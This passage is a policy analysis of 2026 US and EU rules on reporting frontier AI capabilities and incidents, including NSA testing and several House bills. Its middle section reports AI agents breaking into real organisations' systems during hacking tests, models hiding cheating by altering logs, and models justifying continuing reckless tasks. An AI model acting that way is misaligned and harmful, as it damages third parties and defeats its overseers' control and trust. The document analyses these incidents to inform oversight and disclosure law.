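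It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal scheme for approving cloud services. The centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the department that funds them. The extra round of assessment would also have to fit into the 30 days.

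The main argument for leaving the work to the NSA is its expertise. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. That is probably an overstatement, since CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI in July, but CAISI lacks the NSA's long experience of real attacks and code-breaking.

The NSA also has an interest in the models it judges, because a model that is good at breaking into networks is useful to an intelligence agency as well as dangerous in the hands of criminals. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order provides for limits on how the government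 uses the models it receives, but the terms are in the unpublished framework.

### Developers who decline

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if officials had too little time to identify the risks. It also pointed out that the scheme would concentrate sensitive details about models in federal systems, where hackers might try to steal them. The order provided no new money.

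So far the largest companies appear to have cooperated. Three of them reviewed the draft framework, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, and Anthropic promised early access. If VandeHei's account is accurate, the companies also volunteered what they had learned about encryption, which neither the order nor the state laws would clearly have required. This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary scheme can produce useful reports from big American developers, though the threat of export controls makes it hard to know how voluntary their cooperation was.

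The gap is wider for developers of open-weight models. Stan reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview. Commerce could order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled the servers, but it could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. Early testing therefore matters most for open-weight models.

### A threshold that developers cannot see

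A developer can calculate whether it is near 10^26 operations, but it has to ask officials whether it is near the NSA's classified threshold. The order allows developers to ask and lets officials share their assessments with them "as appropriate". A company with security-cleared staff and regular meetings in Washington can do this fairly easily. A start-up may not know that it should ask, which is why Stan describes the secrecy as an advantage for established companies. The public cannot check the results either. OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached the company's own Critical threshold, but outsiders do not know whether the NSA designated the model a covered frontier model.

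Keeping the benchmarks secret keeps their answers out of training data. OpenAI suspected that leaked answers explained GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a public exploit benchmark. Publishing tests drawn from the NSA's own experience could also show foreign governments which attacks it considers effective. Keeping the cut-off secret is useful too, because a developer that knew the exact score could train a model to finish just below it.

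These reasons apply less well to the rest of the scheme. OpenAI publicly describes the abilities that make a model Critical without publishing every test, and the NSA could describe its threshold in similar terms. The framework is not classified, so protecting test questions cannot be the reason the White House has withheld it. VandeHei, who approves of the government's approach, finds it "not entirely clear" why officials keep the heavier scrutiny hidden, though he says it is difficult to warn people about AI's advances without causing panic. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The criteria would let a hospital or a small bank see whether it qualifies for early access, and they would reveal nothing about the tests.

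## Mid-2026: AI agents break into real systems, and who was told

While officials were writing the voluntary framework for testing models, AI agents were breaking into outside organisations' systems. In most known cases, the developer or a government tester had switched off the model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability. The breaches also tested the reporting rules, because officials and victims relied heavily on developers to explain what had happened.

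### The breach of Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They gained administrator-level control of part of those systems and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

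Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On July 20 OpenAI staff connected this activity to the breach and told Hugging Face. OpenAI informed the public the next day.

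OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier signs. In late May, agents in training runs reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal software store, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5, after the agents had gained administrator control of it, and told the store's maker about the flaw the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the activity that led to the breach began the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

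### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, dates the breach to July 18, but the tabled documents are the better source.

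OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, while reviewing billions of earlier runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on September 24.

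Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and called the way it did so unacceptable. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. The government was slow to pass on the warning, but OpenAI had waited at least 29 days to send it.

The direct harm seems to have been small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised. An Australian inquiry is examining whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI and why the country's security agencies did not detect the breach themselves.

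### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own hacking-test runs, starting on July 23. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. It contacted the organisations on July 27 but could not reach one of them at first. The other two had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

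In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It published the fourth case on September 9 and said it had notified everyone affected.

All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside company, which Anthropic identified in its July account as Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database.

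In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour was not the main problem. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in its September assessment, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks.

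The misconfiguration let the models reach the internet, but it doesn't explain why they carried on. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a simulation may not predict behaviour on real systems. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases.

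Anthropic said it had been too confident in July partly because it wanted to disclose the cases quickly. A reporting rule with a short deadline would probably produce more early explanations that turn out wrong, so it should also require a later report on the cause.

### Cases at UK AISI, Meta and Google

On August 4, UK AISI, a British government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain this case. Because a government body was running the test, officials did not have to wait for a developer to tell them about the incident.

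Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Another OpenAI episode became public only because outsiders found it. On September 4, researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. Posting on a wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company, but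 the episode shows the weakness of letting developers choose what to disclose.

### How long each notice took

| Case | Breach | Developer found out | Affected party told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | By July 16, by Hugging Face | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 | September 24, by the prime minister |
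| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | No date given | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By September 9 | No date given | September 9 |

Most of the delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach and up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. Anthropic took about three months to find its April case and about seven months to find its January case.

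### Which reporting duties applied

On the published evidence, no law plainly required a developer to report any of these breaches to a government.

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force. It mostly covers incidents that have caused serious harm, and a state official said the Hugging Face breach did not meet that standard. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover OpenAI's wiki episode either.

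SB 53's exception for models that deceive their developers is harder to rule out. OpenAI's technical report describes models that sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating. This behavior resembles the deception the law describes, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

The closest thing to a federal reporting duty was Anthropic's June promise to tell the government about malicious activity and significant misuse. That promise arguably covered the cases Anthropic found in July, although the company could reply that an accident in its own test was neither.

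The EU's AI Act provides the strongest argument for a duty to report. If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches covered the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's report was due by July 25. The argument is weaker for the Medicare breach because it caused little apparent damage.

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both companies' tests, so the Commission cannot act on them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). But people familiar with the Commission's plans say the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

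The exemption probably protects OpenAI best for the research model it never intended to release. It is a weaker defence for any model already on the EU market when the test took place. Article 2 also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as testing a developer does deliberately to gather data, which does not fit an escaped agent well. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work.

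If the lawyers are right, a developer might have to report an attack by a customer using its model but not an identical attack by its own agents during a test. Outsiders are less likely to learn about the second kind, since only the developer has the test records.

### The American and European inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an Axios report that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic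 over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency can use these powers to check whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, but they do not give it a routine way to learn of future breaches.

The European Commission asked both companies for more information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

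Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, after the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches and all four of Anthropic's cases. How far it can punish earlier conduct may also be disputed.

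### Capability reports and incident reports

Officials learn from capability reports what a model could do, ideally before anyone is harmed, and from incident reports what a model has done. OpenAI made a similar distinction in September, when it called for standards on sharing misalignment incidents as well as the properties of its models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

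More capability reports would probably not have prevented these breaches. UK AISI had already found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and most of the breaches happened while testers were measuring that kind of ability. The developers did not know that their test environments were insecure or how far their models would go to finish a task, and a hacking score measures neither. Anthropic says it saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its own pre-release checks.

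A reporting duty triggered by release would also not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never planned to release it. California's quarterly summaries come closer to covering such a case because they address the risks from internal use, but they don't have to describe individual breaches.

Incident reports, by contrast, had a visible effect. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases within a day. The affected organisations could then start repairs. The Hugging Face breach also provided evidence that simulated networks could not, because the target was a real company whose staff detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident implied its models' "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Anthropic's first three cases show less about the limits of its models' abilities, because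 Claude mostly used basic techniques against weak defences.

A deadline for incident reports can shorten only the delay after discovery. If New York's 72-hour deadline had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 15, which was 26 days before it did. California's 15-day limit would have required the report 14 days before OpenAI made it. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. That would have required better monitoring or a duty to search old records.

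Officials could get earlier warnings if developers also had to report near misses. OpenAI's security alert of June 27, for example, came two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a rule that covered every suspicious run would overwhelm a government office. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million records for closer review, and they contained only the four incidents it already knew about.

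## June to December 2026: Congress weighs capability and compute triggers

In the summer of 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would require AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), a developer would have to report when a model becomes capable of seriously helping an attacker, even if nobody has misused it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would cover developers based on their training compute, revenue and spending, and would require an urgent report only after something has gone wrong. Neither bill had become law by the end of November.

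### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his bill on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce choose the trigger. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and would designate those that meet them as covered. The Secretary could include a compute threshold, but would have to give particular weight to whether a model can carry out the activity the bill makes reportable.

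A developer would have seven days to report once it knows, or reasonably believes, that any of the following has occurred with a covered model:

- **Loss of control:** the model tries to evade oversight, deceive its testers, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
- **Stolen weights:** someone takes the weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model tries to copy them out itself.
- **Cyber capability:** the model could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software, industrial systems or critical infrastructure.
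- **Automated AI research:** the model shows, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up the development of more advanced AI, with serious implications for security.
- **Weapons:** the model could help people who would otherwise be unable to make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- **Near misses:** one of these harms was likely, and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

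The Secretary could add other categories by regulation. The loss-of-control category excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in public use and would be unlikely to behave that way if it were. OpenAI's security alert of June 27, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, would probably have been reportable if the model was covered, though OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test is meant to produce unauthorised access.

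The cyber clause in Moran's bill is broader than the example in Executive Order 14110, which paired discovering flaws with exploiting them. The bill lists discovery, exploitation and several later steps as alternatives, so a model that only finds flaws could qualify. The scale, speed or sophistication must be enough to pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The bill specifies no baseline for "materially", so a developer could argue that its model adds nothing material if a free open-weight model can already do the same work.

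The wording also fits capabilities poorly, because a capability does not "occur" on a particular day as a theft does. The seven days would presumably begin with the first result that gave the developer good reason to believe the model had crossed the threshold. Lawyers could dispute which result that was, so Commerce would need to settle the question in the guidelines the bill requires.

A developer that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence. A report filed 30 days late could therefore cost $60 million. Commerce could subpoena records and witnesses. The department would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or continuing.

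### Limits on using the reports

In return, the bill would protect developers that file reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in civil, criminal or agency proceedings. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information in the report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, and the public could not obtain that information through freedom of information requests.

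The bill makes three exceptions. Officials could still use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. They could hold a developer liable for the underlying conduct if they established it from independent evidence. They could also use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety.

The last exception could be very wide. Thirteen days before Moran introduced the bill, Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using two of its models, citing a national security risk. If a developer reported that its new model was excellent at hacking, officials could argue that a similar order was a response to a risk and therefore permitted. The developer's lawyers would answer that the order was in effect regulation. The bill does not settle which reading is right, so a cautious developer might not rely on its protection.

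### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. The draft also covered fraud, jobs, research and the security of open-source software. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes public safety frameworks, incident reports and audits by licensed outside bodies.

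The draft would have barred states from specifically regulating AI development for three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would have "federalized" the main frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society, AI safety and labour groups objected to the limits on states, and that Republicans warned that regulation could undermine innovation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its limits on state laws made it harmful overall.

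On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model provisions as a separate bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the broader draft. The text changed a good deal on the way:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size test for heavier duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
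| Higher tier | None | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Normal incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Limits on state laws | Three years | No end date |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

A developer with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the FRONTIER Act's spending test but not under California's SB 53, which would give it lighter duties. A research company that had spent the same amount but sold almost nothing would avoid the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties, because the bill sets minimums for both revenue and spending.

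### What section 4 would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer of such a model would have to publish a report by the time of release covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions, and any assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework, with their results. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they would send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

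Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of the model, or certain kinds of deception by the model. A dangerous capability alone does not qualify. If a developer's testers found that a new model could break into most corporate networks, that finding would not start the 72-hour reporting period.

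Even so, the definition is much wider than California's. Theft of weights and loss of control would be reportable even if they hurt nobody, while SB 53 requires death or injury. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers help with a "cyber weapon", as well as with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that gave a criminal group expert help could therefore count even if people directed every step. However, the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, and the expected harm must still exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

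Commerce could learn about a new hacking ability in other ways. A developer could redact its public report but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A developer that first released a model confidentially for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could delay publishing the report only if it gave Commerce the report by the time of that release. A company in the highest tier would also have to hire a licensed verification body, which would report to Commerce at least every six months. If a new capability undermined an earlier favourable finding, the body would have seven days to say so.

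These routes are useful, but they depend on the quality of the assessments. Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, has no cyber threshold. The bill could fix this by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework, but the public report would normally still be published only at release.

Section 8 would give the Commerce Secretary power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. Officials could not use other laws to restrict a model on the same ground unless those laws expressly referred to this section. This is closer to the statutory process Anthropic had asked for in June. Commerce could probably still use export controls to address a different danger, such as the transfer of a model to foreign military intelligence.

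### Thresholds that can only go up

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation. The section gives no power to lower them, so lowering them would take an act of Congress.

This is hard to reconcile with the instructions in the same section, which require the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that dangerous models now needed only 3 × 10^25 operations could respond only by publishing a decision not to raise the threshold.

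The sponsors' public statements suggest why they chose a rule that can only narrow. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A start-up could rely on staying outside the scheme unless Congress voted to include it. That certainty is valuable to investors, but promising it is risky when small models improve so quickly.

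The bill's limits on state laws make the problem worse. They apply to reporting and disclosure rules for anyone who builds an AI model, including developers below the federal threshold, so a state probably couldn't require reports on small models with strong hacking ability. The effect on existing state laws is less clear, because the bill bars only "new substantive obligations" and doesn't define "new".

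### The case for a capability trigger

Governments want these reports because they fear attacks, and a test of hacking ability measures that danger much more directly than a count of arithmetic operations does. The test also remains meaningful when developers learn to train models with less compute. Suppose Commerce set the threshold at building working exploits for half of a fixed set of recent browser flaws. A model that reached this level in 2029 with a hundredth of today's compute would cross it, just as a large model would in 2026.

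A capability trigger would also exempt large models that are poor at hacking. This would reduce developers' burden slightly if they only had to file a report, but more under a bill that adds audits and registration.

Capability reports are also more useful to defenders than compute reports. A hospital can't work out what to repair from a notice that a company is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but it might from a report that the model is unusually good at exploiting a particular kind of industrial controller, if officials passed on the warning in time. Installing repairs across connected systems can take weeks or months, as two senators pointed out in a November letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). A report due within seven days of the first test would often give defenders more time than one due at release.

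In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, had proposed a system for this called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which drew on the way researchers report software flaws. Developers and outside researchers would send evidence of dangerous abilities to a central coordinator in government, through voluntary or mandatory reports, and the coordinator would pass the important ones to the agencies and companies able to respond. Moran's bill would create the mandatory reports and let Commerce share them with other agencies, but it does not require anyone to warn private defenders. It also does not set up a channel for outside researchers, who have often found what a released model can do.

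### Late results, weak tests and missing tests

The main practical objection to a capability trigger is that nobody can measure a model's hacking ability before training it. If officials learned that a model was dangerous only from its test results, it would be too late to ask for better protection of the weights during training, when a thief could already have been copying them. Developers test unfinished versions, so a report under the "reasonably believes" standard might come some weeks before training ends, but still long after a report based on estimated compute.

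A capability trigger also depends on how well testers elicit a model's abilities, so a developer that tested poorly might honestly believe that a dangerous model was safe. Commerce could specify how to run the tests, but no specification would cover a harness that somebody else builds after release. Moran's bill covers people who modify a model's weights, but not a company that leaves them unchanged and builds better software around the model. The original developer would have to report the new ability if it learned of it, for example from news coverage.

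Worse, the duty could discourage testing. A developer that never tests its model for hacking has little basis for a reasonable belief about what it can do, and the bill doesn't expressly require tests. The protections for reports partly address this by reducing the risk a developer takes by testing. The largest companies also have other reasons to test, including their own safety frameworks and the EU's AI Act. A small company that plans to release open weights has fewer reasons to test, and officials could not withdraw its model after release.

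A direct solution is to make testing compulsory. But a law can't use a test's results to decide who must take it, so it needs another trigger, and training compute is the obvious candidate.

### Compute first, then testing

Heim and Koessler's two-stage design follows from this. Compute determines which developers must notify the government and have their models tested, and the test results determine any further duties. Congress could build a similar system by taking the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model and the cyber clause from Moran's bill, then adding a standard set of tests between them.

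The compute threshold could be fairly low, because exceeding it would lead only to a test. The tests are cheap to run. One attempt at a UK AISI cyber range cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts at each of two ranges would cost $1,700. GovAI's highest forecast is 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and testing all of them this way would cost about $520,000. The newest models cost more to run, but skilled people to adapt the test harness and read the records of each attempt would be scarcer than money.

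Officials would still have to expect mistakes. Suppose 100 models pass the filter, ten of them are dangerous, and the tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. Officials would get nine correct warnings and nine false alarms, and would miss one dangerous model. That is tolerable if a warning leads to a closer look, but much less so if it automatically blocks a release.

The design does not cover a capable model below the compute threshold. Officials can test open-weight models without waiting for a report, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and the EU can cover smaller models by designating them. Reports from outside researchers, which the think tank proposed in 2024, would also help. A closed model from a small company would be the hardest to find, although officials could at least withdraw it if they found it.

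### Three models under the two bills

Suppose Commerce set a capability threshold under Moran's bill at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, with no compute requirement. Three developers then finish testing new models on March 1 and plan to release them on May 1:

- **Large and capable:** a company in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it meets the capability threshold.
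- **Small and capable:** a start-up has distilled a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. It has the same hacking ability, and the start-up plans to release the weights.
- **Large and weak at hacking:** a company with $300 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It fails nearly all the hacking tests and has no other dangerous ability.

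| Model | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Compute filter, then tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and capable | Report by March 8 | Risk assessment by May 1; perhaps earlier through the internal-use summary or the verification body | Notice before training, then tests and further duties |
| Small and capable | Report by March 8 | No report | Caught by a filter at 10^25, missed by one at 10^26 |
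| Large and weak at hacking | No report | Public report by May 1, plus a framework, audit and registration | Notice and tests, then no further cyber duties |

Under Moran's bill, officials would get 54 days' notice before the release of the large and capable model. Under the FRONTIER Act, they might get none, but they would probably learn more from the act's outside checks about whether the developer's safeguards worked.

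The small model is the most troubling case. The FRONTIER Act would not require its developer to tell anyone in government about it, and would probably stop a state from imposing such a requirement. Moran's bill would require a report, but only if the Secretary wrote the threshold to cover any model that met it, because Commerce could hardly designate by name a model it had never heard of. The bill also wouldn't make a developer delay release until it had reported, so the start-up could move its release up to March 2 and still report on time six days later.

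A compute trigger would require the third model's developer to write a framework and pay for an annual audit, largely to establish that the model is not dangerous. Those documents would be useful to officials if the model later turned out to be good at something else, such as biology. All three models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, so their developers would have to notify the European Commission if they planned to sell them in the EU.

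### The kill-switch bill

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have 15 days to report a covered incident, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

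The bill covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26. If computing power per dollar has since grown 49% a year for two years, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, $100 million now buys about 3.2 × 10^26. The threshold, measured in operations, therefore rises every year without any official decision.

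As described, the revenue test would exempt a new model during its first months on sale, when officials know least about it, because the model would have earned nothing the previous year. The bill also covers only incidents outside red-teaming and other structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The reporting duty would probably not have applied to that breach, because it began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

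### Congress from August to December

The breach did increase the pressure to act. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On September 9 the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A week later, ten members from both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, urged House leaders to respond to recent "warning shots" before a real catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

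Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

In the Senate, the emphasis was on government testing. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation on October 7 that included a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, then wrote to Jay Clayton, head of the administration's task force on advanced AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Johnson (2026) reported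 in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that the senators wanted agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and for attempts to escape their test environments.

Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again on November 17. Political Wire's *Senators Urge ‘Immediate’ Action On AI Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes their call for the White House to "take immediate action". In the letter, the senators cite the PHP flaws, unauthorised AI agents in bank accounts, and cyberattacks in Japan. They ask the task force to bring together developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and agencies, and to speed up the use of AI tools that find flaws, test repairs and block attacks. Better defences would help whichever trigger Congress chose, and would make early reports more useful because more organisations could act on the warnings.

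On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert about a serious incident would come too late to warn of a capability that nobody had yet misused. Even a late alert could help, though, when a flaw or attack method affects several countries, because a report made only to the US government might never reach the other countries.

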